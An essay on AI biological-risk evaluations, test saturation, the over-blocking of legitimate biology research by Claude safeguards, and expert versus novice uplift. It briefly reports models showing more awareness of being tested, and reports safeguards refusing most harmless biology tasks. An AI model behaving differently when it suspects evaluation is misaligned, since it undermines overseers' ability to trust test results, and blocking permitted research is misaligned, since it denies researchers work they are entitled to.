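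The April 2026 card was better in one respect, in that it stated what would count as a notable result for each test. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't reached CB-2, but complains that it is unclear how much higher the numbers would have had to be to show that it had. He also doubts that this method would catch a dangerous jump in advance.

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. Anthropic considered the Virology Capabilities Test saturated in May 2025 because even its previous model had beaten the experts' score of 22.1%. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the version with images. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview saturates many of its most objective tests, and that it therefore relies more on trends and opinions.

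Earlier results remain useful after saturation because, as Ho and Berg argue, low scores are good evidence that a model adds little risk. But current models score too high for question sets to clear them this way. Newer models are also harder to test automatically. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

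Despite these weaknesses, Ho and Berg concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening the safeguards on Opus 4. In their view, the evaluations didn't provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but didn't rule it out.

### The price of caution

Safeguards adopted without proof of danger also block harmless work. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, but Help Net Security reports that it still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, Opus 5.

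Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An established biology laboratory will probably qualify more easily than a physicist newly interested in a biological question. Scientists who need help outside their own discipline may therefore be the most hindered by the safeguards.

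### Whose uplift matters most

Some people who work on biological risk think developers should worry mainly about novices, because there are so many of them. Others worry more about trained people, who can direct a model and check its output, and so will gain dangerous abilities first. If they are right, a company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will act too late.

The argument from numbers depends on three quantities:

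extra successes = people in the group × share who would try × (T − C)

Here T and C are the chances that an attempt succeeds with and without AI. In this invented example, one person in a million would try in either group:

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected attempts | 10 | 0.02 |
| Rise in the chance of success | 0.1 points | 10 points |
| Expected extra successes | 0.01 | 0.002 |

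If there are 500 times as many novices as experts, and AI raises each expert's chance of success by 100 times as much as each novice's, novices still account for five times as many extra successes. Experts become the bigger concern only if AI raises their chance by more than 500 times as much. That could well happen. If every novice fails in the laboratory even with the model's help, for example, experts account for all of the added risk. This calculation also treats every success as equally harmful, although experts might do more damage.

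Past attacks give some support to the worry about trained people. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had graduate degrees in science, and American investigators blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on a government biodefence researcher. But these attacks happened before AI could help anyone, so they can't show who could carry one out with its help.

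CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic recently blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) reports that the company has since put stronger limits on such research in its latest models. The words "could support" don't establish what the scientists intended, and the case doesn't show how much Claude helped them. A scientist's ordinary work is also more likely than a novice's to look suspicious.

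The trial results partly support each side. Novices with AI did much better on written biology questions and plans, but not clearly better in the laboratory. PhD-level biologists wrote better protocols with Mythos Preview than with the internet alone, but none of those protocols would have worked. The only direct comparison of experts and novices is OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4, in which 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students did written tasks. AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant and the model is now very old.

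No published laboratory trial appears to have measured uplift for trained biologists. The most useful trial would give the same harmless tasks to novices, biologists from neighbouring fields and specialists, with and without a current model. Biologists from neighbouring fields may matter most, because they far outnumber specialists and already know how to work in a laboratory.

Whether trained people are the greater danger affects how companies should release their models. Offering Fable to everyone and Mythos to approved organisations protects mainly against the large number of unknown users. If trained people are the greater danger, safety depends much more on how well Anthropic checks the organisations that apply and their staff.
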